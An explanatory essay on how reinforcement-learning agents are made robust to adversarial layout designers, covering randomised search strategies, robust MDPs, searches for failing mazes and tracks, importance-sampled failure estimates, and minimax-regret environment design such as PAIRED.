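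A designer who fixes the layout before the episode is oblivious in this sense, even if it knows the network's weights. A designer who builds the maze while the agent walks through it is adaptive. It gains a further advantage if the agent's regret is measured against the best route through the finished maze, because that route is chosen in hindsight. In the corridor, each time the agent opens a door, such a designer can place the goal behind one that is still closed. Every searcher then has to open all n doors, whether or not it shuffles their order, although the best route through the finished layout opens only one.

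### Searching along a line and around obstacles

Opening a door takes the same effort wherever it is, but a robot also has to walk to it. *Searching in an Unknown Environment* (Kao, Reif and Tate, 1996) analyses a short-sighted cow at a crossroads that has to find a field an unknown distance away along one of the paths. With two paths, this is the same as searching a line in both directions. An algorithm's competitive ratio is the worst-case ratio of the distance walked to the distance to the goal, ignoring a fixed constant.

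The usual deterministic method is to walk 1 metre one way, return, walk 2 metres the other way, return, and keep doubling the distance. The designer does best by putting the goal just beyond a turning point. If the searcher turned back at 8 metres, it goes 16 metres in the wrong direction and returns before reaching the goal, so it walks about 2 × (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) + 8 = 70 metres in total. The ratio of the distance walked to the goal's distance from the start approaches 9 as the distances grow, and Baeza-Yates, Culberson and Rawlins proved that no deterministic method can guarantee a lower ratio.

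Randomising the turning points stops a designer from exploiting them, because the designer can't predict where they will be. In the randomised version, all the random draws take place before the cow sets off. A coin toss decides the first direction, and the first leg has length r^x, with x drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each later leg is r times as long as the one before. Kao and colleagues show that the expected ratio is 1 + (1 + r)/ln r, which is lowest at r ≈ 3.59, where it is about 4.59. To prove that this is optimal, they use Yao's principle. They spread the goal almost evenly over all scales of distance and show that every deterministic search does at least this badly on average.

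With more paths, randomness still improves the ratio by less than a factor of two. For a large number of paths w, the best deterministic ratio is about 5.44w and the best randomised ratio is about 3.09w.

The two-path search also arises in two dimensions. Kao and colleagues point out that a robot that hits an obstacle on a cluttered warehouse floor has to find the nearest corner without knowing which way it lies. A designer who knows where the robot turns back can place a long crate so that its nearer end lies just beyond that point. Randomness can help much more when there are shortcuts between paths and exploring one path reveals something about the others. For this problem, known as layered graph traversal, Fiat and colleagues found an improvement that grows exponentially with the number of paths.

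### When the environment's choices are linked

Another branch of theory explains why some robust agents need no randomness at all. A Markov decision process is the basic model of reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the full state, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only that these probabilities belong to some set 𝒫, and it maximises its return under the worst of them:

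max over π of min over p ∈ 𝒫 of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …].

The literature calls whoever picks p "nature". The structure of 𝒫 determines what kind of policy is best.

If nature can choose separately for every combination of state and action, some deterministic policy without memory is optimal. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) introduced the term "rectangularity" for this condition. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) credits the result to Iyengar and, independently, to Nilim and El Ghaoui. The result holds because each action has its own worst-case value, however likely the agent is to choose the others. Mixing actions gives a weighted average of those values, which can't exceed the largest.

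In the corridor, this nature can make each door empty if the agent opens it, which in effect lets nature act after the agent does. Every policy scores 0, so randomness doesn't help, but only because nature may build an unsolvable layout.

If exactly one door must have the goal behind it, nature's choices for the different actions are linked. The lecture slides *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, 2026) illustrate such a link with two actions whose outcomes depend on the same unknown number ξ between 0 and 1. If the left door succeeds with probability ξ and the right door with probability 1 − ξ, always choosing the same door has a worst-case success probability of 0, while choosing by a fair coin flip succeeds with probability ½ξ + ½(1 − ξ) = ½ for every ξ. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that when nature's choices are linked across the actions in a state,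 every optimal policy may be randomised.

When different states are linked, the best policy may need both randomness and memory. Even computing the worst case of one given policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. But *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) describes a model that ties the transition probabilities of different states to shared underlying factors, and a deterministic policy is still optimal there if the factors satisfy a rectangularity condition.

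When a layout stays fixed for a whole episode, the designer's choices are linked across places and time steps. A wall between two cells blocks movement both ways, a goal behind door 4 rules out a goal behind door 5, and the wall and the goal are still there 50 steps later. Results that assume independent choices therefore don't show that a deterministic policy is safe against a layout designer.

If nature's choice is permanent, the agent can also learn about it. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) compares agents with and without memory against natures that may or may not change their choices over time. The results depend heavily on whether nature's options form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two options is also an option. If they do, and nature's choices are linked only between actions in the same state, a randomising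 agent gains nothing from memory.

Layouts are not convex, because a blend of "goal behind door 1" and "goal behind door 2" is a goal whose place is redrawn at every try. With ten doors and a goal redrawn evenly each time, an empty door tells the agent nothing, and any agent needs ten tries on average. If the goal stays put, the agent can cross off each empty door and needs 5.5. Wang and colleagues found that their counterexamples to memoryless policies all rest on this ability to learn about nature during the run. They also construct a policy that explores early and uses what it finds, and prove that it approaches the optimum as the horizon lengthens. (If one averages over the possible layouts instead of taking the worst, the learning problem becomes what researchers call an epistemic POMDP.)

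### Randomness in place of memory

An agent may also benefit from randomness when nobody is working against it. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, give an example with two actions and two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and takes the agent to the other state, while the other action earns a reward of −R and leaves it where it is. The action that earns R is different in each state.

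A deterministic policy without memory always takes the same action, so at best it earns R once and then loses R at every step. A policy that tosses a fair coin earns 0 on average. An agent that simply alternates between the two actions loses at most one step and earns R at every step afterwards. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, no memory | −8 at best |
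| Fair coin, no memory | 0 |
| Alternating actions | 8 at worst |
| Agent that sees the true state | 10 |

Each of these gaps grows without limit as R increases. Here randomness is a poor substitute for one bit of memory, and a developer who can add memory should do so. In the corridor with a single try, only randomness helps, not memory, because it keeps the designer from predicting the agent's choice. If sampled actions beat deterministic ones, a developer can't tell from that result alone which explanation applies, but repeating the comparison with an agent that has memory would help.

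### Two small tests

Littman tested the value of randomness against a trained opponent in a game of soccer on a 4 by 5 grid. On each turn, two players simultaneously choose to move in one of the four compass directions or stand still, and the computer carries out their choices in random order. A player with the ball who runs into the other player loses it. A defender who knows where the attacker will go next can therefore stand there and block it indefinitely, so every deterministic attack has a perfect defence.

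He trained four policies for a million steps each. Two used Q-learning, a standard method for learning the best deterministic policy. The other two used minimax-Q, his variant, which solves a small matrix game in each state and can therefore learn to randomise. With each method, he trained one policy against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a second learner of the same kind. He then froze all four policies and trained a new challenger against each.

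| Policy | Won against random player | Won against hand-written player | Won against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, trained against random play | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q, trained against itself | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning, trained against random play | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning, trained against itself | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learning policy trained against itself had the best record against both fixed opponents, yet it won none of about 1,200 games against a challenger trained to beat it. Results against fixed opponents were therefore a poor predictor of worst-case performance. In theory, the minimax-Q policies should have broken even against their own challengers, and Littman attributes the shortfall to incomplete training.

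The comparison doesn't isolate randomness, since the two methods also differ in what they assume about the opponent during training. A cleaner test would have made the minimax-Q policies always choose their most probable action. The challenger also differs from a layout because it reacts throughout the game. But like a designer who commits in advance, it has to choose its move without seeing the action the attacker has just drawn at random. Littman notes that games where the players take turns always have an optimal deterministic policy.

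The room with the foe, in which Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow and A2C, resembles the doors example more closely because the foe hides the reward before the agent moves. Rainbow had no direct way to learn a random policy, but it learned to push against the wall until one of the random actions left over from training moved it left or right, which made its choice of box random. At ε = 0.01, if random actions are spread evenly over the four directions, a sideways move takes 200 steps on average, twice the maximum length of an episode.

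In one of the experiment's two other rooms, a friend tries to put the reward where it expects the agent to go, so the best policy is to always pick the same box. An agent that tossed a coin there would miss the reward half the time. In the other room, the reward's location is random, and the agent does best by learning which box contains it more often. A2C, which learns its action probabilities directly, did well in all three rooms, but the researchers trained it separately in each, so it never had to tell whether it faced a friend or a foe.

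Both experiments agree with the theory and show that learned policies can acquire useful randomness when trained against an opponent that punishes predictability. Neither experiment tests an agent navigating around walls placed by an adversary, and the second used only two boxes and small networks.

### What randomising costs

An agent that randomises gives up some average return whenever it has good reason to prefer one action. Suppose an agent can open only one of ten doors, and the goal is behind door 1 in 90 per cent of layouts and equally likely to be behind any of the other nine in the remaining 10 per cent. Always opening door 1 succeeds 90 per cent of the time on average, but never when the goal is behind another door. Choosing a door uniformly at random succeeds 10 per cent of the time in every layout. An agent that picks between these two policies with equal probability succeeds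 50 per cent of the time on average and at least 5 per cent of the time in any layout, so each percentage point of guaranteed success lowers average success by eight points.

If the agent can retry, random choice protects it with much less loss of average performance. An agent that opens door 1 first and then tries the other nine in a random order needs 1.5 tries on average, the same as one that tries them in a fixed order, but its worst case falls from 10 tries to an expected 6. Shuffling only among options that look equally good doesn't increase the average number of tries. Kao and Littman (1997) argue in *Algorithms for Informed Cows* that planning for the worst case is often too conservative for a searcher that knows something about where goals tend to be.

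Littman's results show a similar drawback. All four policies won over 99 per cent of their games against the random player, but the cautious minimax-Q policies took much longer to win. In 100,000 steps they finished 6,500 and 7,200 games, while the Q-learning policy trained for that opponent finished 11,300.

Random actions can also be dangerous. On an island where the agent must keep out of the water, both agents that Leike and colleagues tested learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times during training. The risk continues after training if the agent still takes random actions. Suppose a robot takes a random action on 1 per cent of its steps, and one direction in four leads over an edge. On a 40-step path along that edge, it will fall almost one time in ten.

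A developer who intends to leave randomness in a policy should train it with a learning rule that accounts for that randomness. In another of their environments, a flask of whisky is worth 5 points but makes 90 per cent of the agent's later actions random, which delays its arrival at a coin worth 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because its learning rule values each action as if the agent would act perfectly afterwards. With Sarsa, a rule that takes the agent's own random actions into account, Rainbow learned to walk around the flask.

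Much of the danger comes from randomising every step, which isn't necessary to protect against a fixed layout. The cow draws her numbers once, before she sets out, and then follows a deterministic plan. A robot could likewise choose at random among several safe, complete routes or search orders, and never take a random step near an edge. It would need a new draw for every episode, since a designer who has watched one run could otherwise predict the next. The operator can record each draw so that engineers can replay a failure exactly, as long as the designer doesn't see the draw before choosing the layout.

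## Experiments that search for layouts on which trained agents fail

Testing a trained agent on random layouts can easily miss rare failures. If the agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, the first failure comes after 1/p episodes on average, and a tester needs about 3/p episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. An agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes will probably show no failures in a test of several thousand. Researchers therefore use a program to choose the layouts, based on information already gathered about the agent.

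### Simple mazes that defeat good navigators

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues ran such a search against agents that navigate procedurally generated three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. Trained agents had recently matched human performance on these mazes on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the agents still did very badly on some of them.

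DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, the laboratory's own account of the work, describes the search as derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. Derivative-free means that the program uses only the agent's scores. It doesn't need the network's weights, and it doesn't have to calculate how a tiny shift in a wall would change the agent's actions, which would make little sense when a wall is either there or not. A search of this type usually runs in a cycle:

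1. The program proposes a batch of mazes.
2. It runs the agent on each maze, several times if anything in the episode is random, and averages the rewards.
3. It keeps the mazes with the lowest averages.
4. It makes a new batch by altering those mazes, for instance by moving a few walls, and returns to step 2.

The search found surprisingly simple mazes in which the agents never reached the goal. A perfect agent would score well in such mazes, so the low reward must result from the policy rather than a distant goal.

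Mazes that made one agent fail also made other agents fail, including agents with significantly different network architectures. An attacker may therefore not need access to the target agent, and could instead train a similar one, search for mazes that make it fail, and build one of those.

Transfer is also a clue to the cause of the failures. If each network got stuck because of its own quirks, a maze tuned to one would seldom trap another. Shared failures suggest a cause in the agents' common history, and Ruderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the distribution of training mazes was biased. But the agents may have had other things in common, such as how they turned the network's output into actions, so transfer alone doesn't show that the training mazes were the cause.

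An agent with a first-person view can't see around corners, so matching human performance in unfamiliar mazes practically requires memory and some habit of looking around. These agents could therefore, in principle, have explored the simple mazes, but whatever they had learned about exploring didn't carry over. Determinism isn't needed to explain the result, since a policy that samples its actions can still put nearly all its probability on the wrong moves.

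### Learning from an agent's weaker versions

A search that records only success or failure is ineffective when the agent almost never fails, because nearly every layout gives the same result, with no indication of which ones came close to causing a failure. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* by using data from training, when the agent still failed often.

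The experiments used two simulated tasks. In the driving task, a car drives alone on a racetrack and fails if it hits a wall. The layout is the shape of the track, which is described by 12 numbers. In the humanoid task, a simulated body has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres. The layout is only the body's starting pose. The researchers took these poses from successful runs of a separately trained agent, so another policy had already kept its balance from each of them. There was no similar guarantee that every track could be driven without a crash, although the agents got round nearly all of them.

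At test time, the driver always took its most probable action. The humanoid used D4PG, a method that learns a deterministic policy and adds noise to it during training. Memory probably matters little in either task, since the humanoid already observes its joint angles and velocities, and the driver observes the car's motion and the shape of the nearby track. Exploration at test time can also help little, because the first fall or collision ends the episode before the agent can use what it learns from the mistake.

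Let f\*(x) be the probability that a finished agent fails on layout x. If testers knew f\*, they could find a failure fastest by running the agent repeatedly on the layout where f\* is highest. They have to learn an estimate f instead, but the finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough data. The median humanoid failed once in about 110,000 random episodes, and its whole training lasted fewer than 300,000. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained f, a small neural network, on the log of the agents' training, using each episode's layout, outcome, stage of training and amount of noise in the agent's actions. They left out the earliest episodes, when the agents failed very often.

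The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in related ways. In the ideal case,

f\*(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ),

where g is the difficulty of the layout and h is the clumsiness of the version θ (here θ stands for the agent's version, not for a layout). A version that fails 100 times as often then supplies examples for learning g 100 times as fast. An inaccurate estimate of h does no harm, because the search only has to rank layouts for a single agent.

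To find a failure, the program draws a batch of random layouts (1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses) and runs the agent on the layout with the highest f. If the agent succeeds, the program draws a new batch. The table shows the expected number of episodes before the first failure, as the median over five agents, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Search method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
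| Random layouts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Replaying failures from training | No failures found | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
| Guided by the failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

Replaying an agent's past failures is easy and takes little compute, but it can miss all the failures that remain. One of the five humanoids had learned to handle every pose that had once made it fall, yet it still fell from other poses.

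The search needed fewer episodes because the predictor screened a batch of poses before each one. With 10,000 poses per batch, it scored about 330,000 poses over 33 episodes, and the agent would have failed on about three of them. Only about one batch in 11 contained a failure, so even a perfect predictor would have needed about 11 episodes. The learned predictor was therefore within a factor of about three of the best possible for that batch size. When the batches were ten times as large, the median number of episodes fell by a factor of 2.4.

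The gain in time is smaller but still large. Random testing took 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while the guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. In driving, random testing took 2.7 hours, while the guided search took about 1 minute, plus 5 minutes for training.

This designer is also mild, because it only picks from layouts that the environment's own random generator produces. A user could therefore meet the same failures by chance. A designer that could build any track or pose might find much worse failures.

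### Estimating the failure rate from a biased search

A guided search doesn't reveal how common failures are, because it goes looking for them. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws layouts from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and gives each failure less weight the more q has over-represented its layout:

p̂ = (1/T) × Σ w(xₜ)Cₜ, with w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here T is the number of test episodes, p(x) is the ordinary probability of layout x, and Cₜ is 1 if the agent fails in episode t and 0 otherwise. As long as q gives some probability to every layout where the agent can fail, the average of p̂ over many repetitions equals the true failure rate, and the choice of q affects only how much p̂ varies between repetitions. Uesato and colleagues prove that this variation is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f\*(x), and they use f in place of the unknown f\*. To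 sample from this q, the program draws random layouts and accepts each with probability √f(x).

Suppose one start in 1,000 is hard, and the agent fails on a quarter of its attempts from hard starts but only one in a million from the others. If f is accurate, the program accepts hard starts with probability 0.5 and easy ones with probability 0.001, so hard starts make up a third of the tests. A failure on a hard start then counts as 0.003 of a failure, and a failure on an easy start counts as 1.5. The tester sees a failure about once in 12 episodes, compared with about once in 4,000 under random testing. The estimate is still correct on average.

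The square root spreads the tests more evenly than f itself would. A layout where the agent fails one time in 100 contributes to the total, and measuring its failure rate takes many runs. If each layout gave the same result on every run, f\* would be 0 or 1 everywhere and the square root would make no difference.

The guided estimate needed 750 driving episodes to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 11,000. For the humanoid, the guided estimate needed 15,000 episodes and random testing needed 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold gains are much smaller than those for finding a single failure, because an estimate must account for every kind of failure the agent has. If the predictor greatly underestimates the probability of one kind, the estimate will usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

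The researchers also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing could not distinguish among them. Using the guided estimates, they picked a version more than three times as robust as the one random testing would have selected. Later versions weren't consistently safer, so a developer who deployed the last one could have done worse. This fits the earlier point that training for average return does little to correct a rare failure.

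### Designers that build mazes and place obstacles

A designer can also learn to build layouts from scratch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Design Games*, trained a neural network to add walls one at a time to empty grids ranging from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8 cells. The agent starts in the north-west corner and has to reach the south-east corner. The designer's reward increases with the number of steps the agent takes. The designer may not block the route, so every maze is solvable.

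The researchers trained the designer separately against four agents. Three follow fixed rules, and the fourth is a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that rates each of the four moves from the full map and the agent's position. They limited the network's size and training time so that it would play imperfectly.

| Agent | Choice of action | Memory | What the designer built |
|---|---|---|---|
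| Optimal | Shortest route | None needed | One long, narrow path without forks |
| Depth-first search | Fixed order: east, south, north, west | Cells visited and the way back | Broad areas with a single entrance |
| Right-hand rule | Fixed | Current heading | Highly symmetric mazes with zigzag walls |
| DQN | Top-rated move, with some random moves | None | Many forks |

Using only each agent's step count, the designer found a different weakness in each one. Against depth-first search, it found a large dead-end area where the agent visits every cell twice, which is the kind of delaying attack that theory predicts. The right-hand rule was also safe from permanent traps, because the start and the goal both lie on the outer wall, and an agent that follows that wall eventually reaches the goal. If the designer had been free to choose the start, it could have made the agent circle a pillar forever.

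The mazes built against the optimal agent are not failures in any useful sense, since its regret on them is zero.

The DQN result bears most directly on determinism, because the designer learned to trap this agent with forks even though it sometimes acted at random. The agent had no memory, but it saw the whole map, so in principle it had no need to explore. It failed because it misjudged which branch to take. Zhang and colleagues also mention its random moves as a reason the forks worked, because a random step at a fork can send the agent the wrong way.

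An attacker who can't rebuild the whole maze may still be able to add an obstacle. In *Gradient Band-based Adversarial Training for Generalized Attack Immunity of A3C Path Finding* (2018), Chen, Niu and colleagues added short barriers to maps on which they had trained a simulated robot. The training method, A3C, learns a probability for each action and an estimate of how much reward to expect from each position. Like Wang and Liu in their kitchen experiment, Chen's team examined the network's internals. They found that barriers worked best along the band where the estimated reward rises most steeply, and used this to write a rule for placing barriers on any map. They reported that the rule's precision was at least 91.91 per cent.

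The barriers left a way round, and a robot trained by Q-learning took it. The A3C robot either never arrived or took ten to several hundred times as long as usual. In a fixed map with S free cells, a deterministic agent without memory arrives within S steps or not at all, so a robot that arrives after hundreds of times its usual number of steps probably has some randomness, some memory, or both. Q-learning normally produces a deterministic policy, so this difference between the robots doesn't support the idea that determinism made the A3C robot vulnerable, though the two methods differ in many other ways.

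Adversarial obstacles do much less harm to a robot that can recalculate its route. *Exploring Adversarial Obstacle Attacks in Search-based Path Planning for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested them against A\*, a standard algorithm that computes the shortest route on a map. The attacker added the obstacle while the robot was under way, and the robot lost some time but planned a new path. Obstacles near the start of the route did less damage because the robot could switch routes with little backtracking. A\* is normally deterministic too, but the robot was protected because it used the changed map to plan a new route.

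### Whether determinism was to blame

These searches prove that failing layouts exist, but not that determinism causes the failures. Showing that it does requires changing only how the agent picks its actions. Uesato and colleagues made this change with their driving agent. On random tracks, its failure rate fell by roughly half when it acted deterministically, always taking its most probable action instead of sampling.

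The measured halving of the crash rate doesn't show which version a designer would prefer to attack. The deterministic driver might crash every time on one track in 1,000 and never on the others, while the random driver crashes with probability 1 in 500 on every track. A designer would then much prefer the deterministic one. But the crash rate could also have halved because determinism helped on every track.

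A better experiment would run the same trained network many times on each failing layout, both with deterministic actions and with sampled ones. If determinism is responsible for the failures, the deterministic version will fail every time and the sampling version much less often. The tester would then need to repeat the search against the sampling version, because layouts chosen to make one version fail make the other look better.

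Repeated runs also matter because a single failure may be due to chance if the agent or the simulator is random.

### Searching for many different failures

Developers usually want a list of distinct faults, but a program that searches only for the lowest score tends to find the same fault repeatedly. Changing a track or map one detail at a time is also slow and often produces nonsensical layouts. Everett, Cobb and colleagues (2019), in *Optimising Worlds to Evaluate and Influence Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed the second problem by training a generative model on example layouts. The model turns a short list of numbers into a plausible layout, and the program searches over those numbers.

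In a racing game, the search program found a rare track with many sharp corners on which the agent consistently crashed, earning a reward of 0.13. On its best track, which was roughly a rectangle, the agent earned 0.99. The policy may have crashed so consistently because it was deterministic, but any policy that takes corners too fast would do the same. In a game where four agents harvest a resource that regrows faster in clusters, the program cut their average reward from 0.61 to 0.05. We can learn little about the policies from part of this drop, because the program spread the resource out so that it regrew more slowly, which lowers the reward available to any agent.

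To avoid finding the same kind of failure repeatedly, quality-diversity search divides the agent's possible behaviours into cells and keeps the worst layout found so far in each. It can therefore keep a layout that causes a new kind of failure even if other layouts are worse. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) applies this method to robots that follow written instructions. When its search stalls, it restarts from the worst layout in one of the occupied cells.

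*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) built on the failure predictor with Indago, a tool that also learns to predict failures from the training log. Indago keeps altering layouts to raise the predicted chance of failure, whereas Uesato and colleagues pick the most dangerous layout from a random batch. Indago found 50 per cent more failures than earlier techniques.

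Finding more failures doesn't necessarily mean finding different ones, as Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) point out in *The Pursuit of Diversity*. Their version of Indago, called Indago-Nexus, searches for layouts that are likely to cause a failure and are also far from those it has already chosen. They counted two failures as distinct if the agent's movements fell into different clusters. By that count, Indago-Nexus found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures than Indago for a self-driving car and up to 40 per cent more for a self-parking car.

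Indago's predictor estimates the probability of failure directly from a layout. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a world model, a network that learns to simulate what happens next. DreamTest simulates the whole episode several times for each layout, including the agent's actions, estimates whether each run ends in failure, and averages the results. The researchers write the agent's policy as aₜ = π(oₜ), an action computed from the current observation alone, so these agents have no memory beyond what the observation contains.

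Each method could test 50 layouts in the simulator. The table shows how many produced a new failure, on average over ten repetitions, for the best combination of predictor and search algorithm.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best earlier predictor | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |

The humanoid difference could be due to chance. In parking, random testing found only 0.5 new failures per 50 layouts, so guided search clearly helps. About 35 of the parking layouts that DreamTest submitted were harmless or repeated failures already in the training log, which its best search for parking uses as a starting point. A failure is any episode in which the car hits something or doesn't park. Nobody has to show that another policy could have succeeded, so some failures may reflect the difficulty of the layout more than a weakness in the policy.

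Xu and colleagues also found two flaws in how earlier studies had measured success. The training log records how the agent did during training, but the finished agent may do better or worse. When they ran the finished humanoid again on 10,658 logged starting poses, it succeeded on 439 that the log listed as failures and failed on 406 that the log listed as successes. About 7 per cent of the logged episodes were failures, so the finished humanoid succeeded on more than half of the poses where the log recorded a failure. The assumption that weak versions fail in the same places as the finished agent is therefore only partly true, at least for this humanoid. A predictor can still learn from the weak versions what kinds of pose are dangerous.

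The other flaw is that some search programs start from known failures and may just return them. Counting those as discoveries inflates the score. Xu and colleagues count a failure as new only if its layout differs from every recorded failure, but a difference in the fourth decimal place is enough. They therefore also grouped the failures by how the agent moved, varying the number of clusters from 2 to 40. DreamTest covered the most clusters at almost every setting.

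Such predictors are more useful to developers than to attackers, because using them requires the training log. The maze search by Ruderman and colleagues requires only the ability to run the agent, or perhaps just a similar one.

### Training on the layouts found

A developer can train agents on the layouts where a search found failures. Everett and colleagues collected racetracks on which the agent crashed more than half the time and trained new agents on those tracks alone. The crash rate fell from 0.11 to 0.04. The new agents drove more slowly, which reduced their reward by 5 per cent.

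Chen and colleagues retrained their robot on a single map with a barrier, then tested it on the other barriers that had defeated the original robot. They report a precision of at least 93.89 per cent for this protection. All those barriers came from the same placement rule, so an attacker who ran a new search against the retrained robot might defeat it more often.

Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test, which cut the agents' failure rate about twentyfold. When they then ran the guided search on these agents, the median agent still crashed within about five episodes.

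## How agents are trained against a layout designer

After an agent is retrained once on the layouts that defeated it, the designer can look for new layouts that defeat it. Unsupervised environment design therefore repeats the process throughout training. The designer, a program, chooses layouts based on the agent's current policy, the agent trains on them, and the designer chooses again. The outcome depends heavily on how the designer scores layouts.

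### Why low return is the wrong target

The simplest designer minimises the agent's return, which leads it to block every path to the goal. The agent learns nothing useful from such layouts because every attempt fails, and nothing it does can make the designer produce different ones.

Dennis and colleagues encountered this problem with a simulated hopping robot. Their adversary pushed on the robot's joints instead of arranging a layout, and they limited the adversary's strength for the first 300 rounds. After they lifted the limit, the return-minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero, where it stayed for the rest of training.

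An agent can also learn to give up from training on impossible layouts. In the example below, each move slightly reduces the reward. The table gives made-up returns on three layouts for a policy that stays at the start and one that searches for the goal.

| | Open room | Maze | Sealed goal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible return | 95 | 80 | 0 | |
| Return from staying put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
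| Return from searching | 90 | 60 | −10 | −10 |
| Regret of staying put | 95 | 80 | 0 | 95 |
| Regret of searching | 5 | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Staying put has the better worst-case return, because searching wastes effort when the agent can't reach the goal. A developer who trained for worst-case return would therefore get an agent that never leaves the start. Searching has by far the smaller worst-case regret.

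Training for average return can also select the wrong policy, and changing the training distribution doesn't always help. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 on each of five layouts, which counts as success. Five other policies each score 100 on four layouts and 0 on the fifth, and each fails on a different layout. Whatever probabilities the developer gives the layouts, at least one of these five averages 80 or more, which is higher than the reliable policy's 75. The reliable policy ranks first if policies are judged by their largest regret, meaning the furthest they fall short of the best score on any layout. Its largest regret is 25, compared with 100 for each of the others.

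### The minimax regret game

Minimax regret training looks for the policy that achieves

min over π of max over θ of [U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ)],

where π\* is again the best policy for layout θ. This is a game in which the designer's gain is the agent's loss. The first term depends only on the layout, so once the designer has chosen, the agent reduces its regret simply by raising its return, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Only the designer needs to know or estimate the best possible return.

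The game is in equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. By the minimax theorem, the agent's policy at equilibrium has the lowest worst-case regret of any policy.

Dennis and colleagues show when such a policy solves every solvable layout. Let C be the gap between the lowest return for a success and the highest return for a failure. They assume that returns for success differ from one another by less than C, that the same holds for failures, and that some single policy solves every solvable layout. The proof is short:

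1. That policy's regret is below C everywhere. On a solvable layout, it and the best policy both succeed, so their returns differ by less than C. On an unsolvable layout, both fail, and again the difference is less than C.
2. A policy that fails on a solvable layout has a regret of at least C there.
3. The policy with the smallest largest regret must therefore solve every solvable layout.

The three-layout table meets these conditions. The lowest success is 60 and the highest failure is 0, so C is 60. The successes span only 35 points, and the failures span only 10.

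The proof assumes that a policy either always succeeds or always fails on a given layout, and its conclusion can be false if the agent may randomise. In the five-layout example, an agent that picks one of the five rivals at random before each episode averages 80 on every layout. Its largest regret is 20, lower than the reliable policy's 25, but it fails one time in five on each layout. This cannot happen if every success earns the same return and every failure earns the same lower return, because a policy that always succeeds then has zero regret and any chance of failure raises regret above zero.

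### Conditions that are hard to meet

The usual maze reward violates the condition on returns. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of a possible T earns 1 − 0.9 × M/T, and one that never arrives earns 0. Successful returns therefore range from 0.1 to almost 1, and the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than a failure. If an agent has a regret of 0.4 on a maze that it solves slowly, it can fail on a long maze whose best return is 0.3 without raising its largest regret.

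A policy that solves every solvable layout may not exist either. In the room with two boxes, for example, every policy has a regret of at least one half on some layout. A designer that looks for high regret may keep choosing such layouts, where the agent can't improve, and neglect others where it could. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* calls this problem regret stagnation.

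The agent's network must also be able to represent the policy, which includes having enough memory. The designer must be able to produce the layouts that the agent will face. For example, training an agent against every arrangement of walls doesn't guarantee that it can handle a locked door. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, warn that their methods can't be expected to produce robust policies if the training layouts don't match the intended use closely enough.

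Finally, the original results assume that training reaches an equilibrium. Small departures from it can matter, because an agent whose largest regret is slightly above the minimum may have crossed the threshold C and be failing on a solvable layout.

### PAIRED

The best return on a layout is normally unknown. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), which Dennis and colleagues introduced along with the theory, estimates it with a second agent. The protagonist is the agent that the developer wants to train, the antagonist is another agent of the same kind, and the generator is a network that builds layouts. In mazes, each round of training works as follows:

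1. The generator starts with an empty grid of 13 by 13 cells. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the finished maze several times.
3. The program estimates the regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The generator and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

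In a sealed maze both agents earn 0, so the generator gains nothing by building one. It gains most from mazes that the antagonist solves quickly and the protagonist doesn't solve at all. With the reward given above and a limit of 250 steps, the generator earns 0.96 for such a maze if the antagonist needs 10 steps and 0.64 if it needs 100. This rewards the generator for starting with easy mazes and building harder ones only as the protagonist improves.

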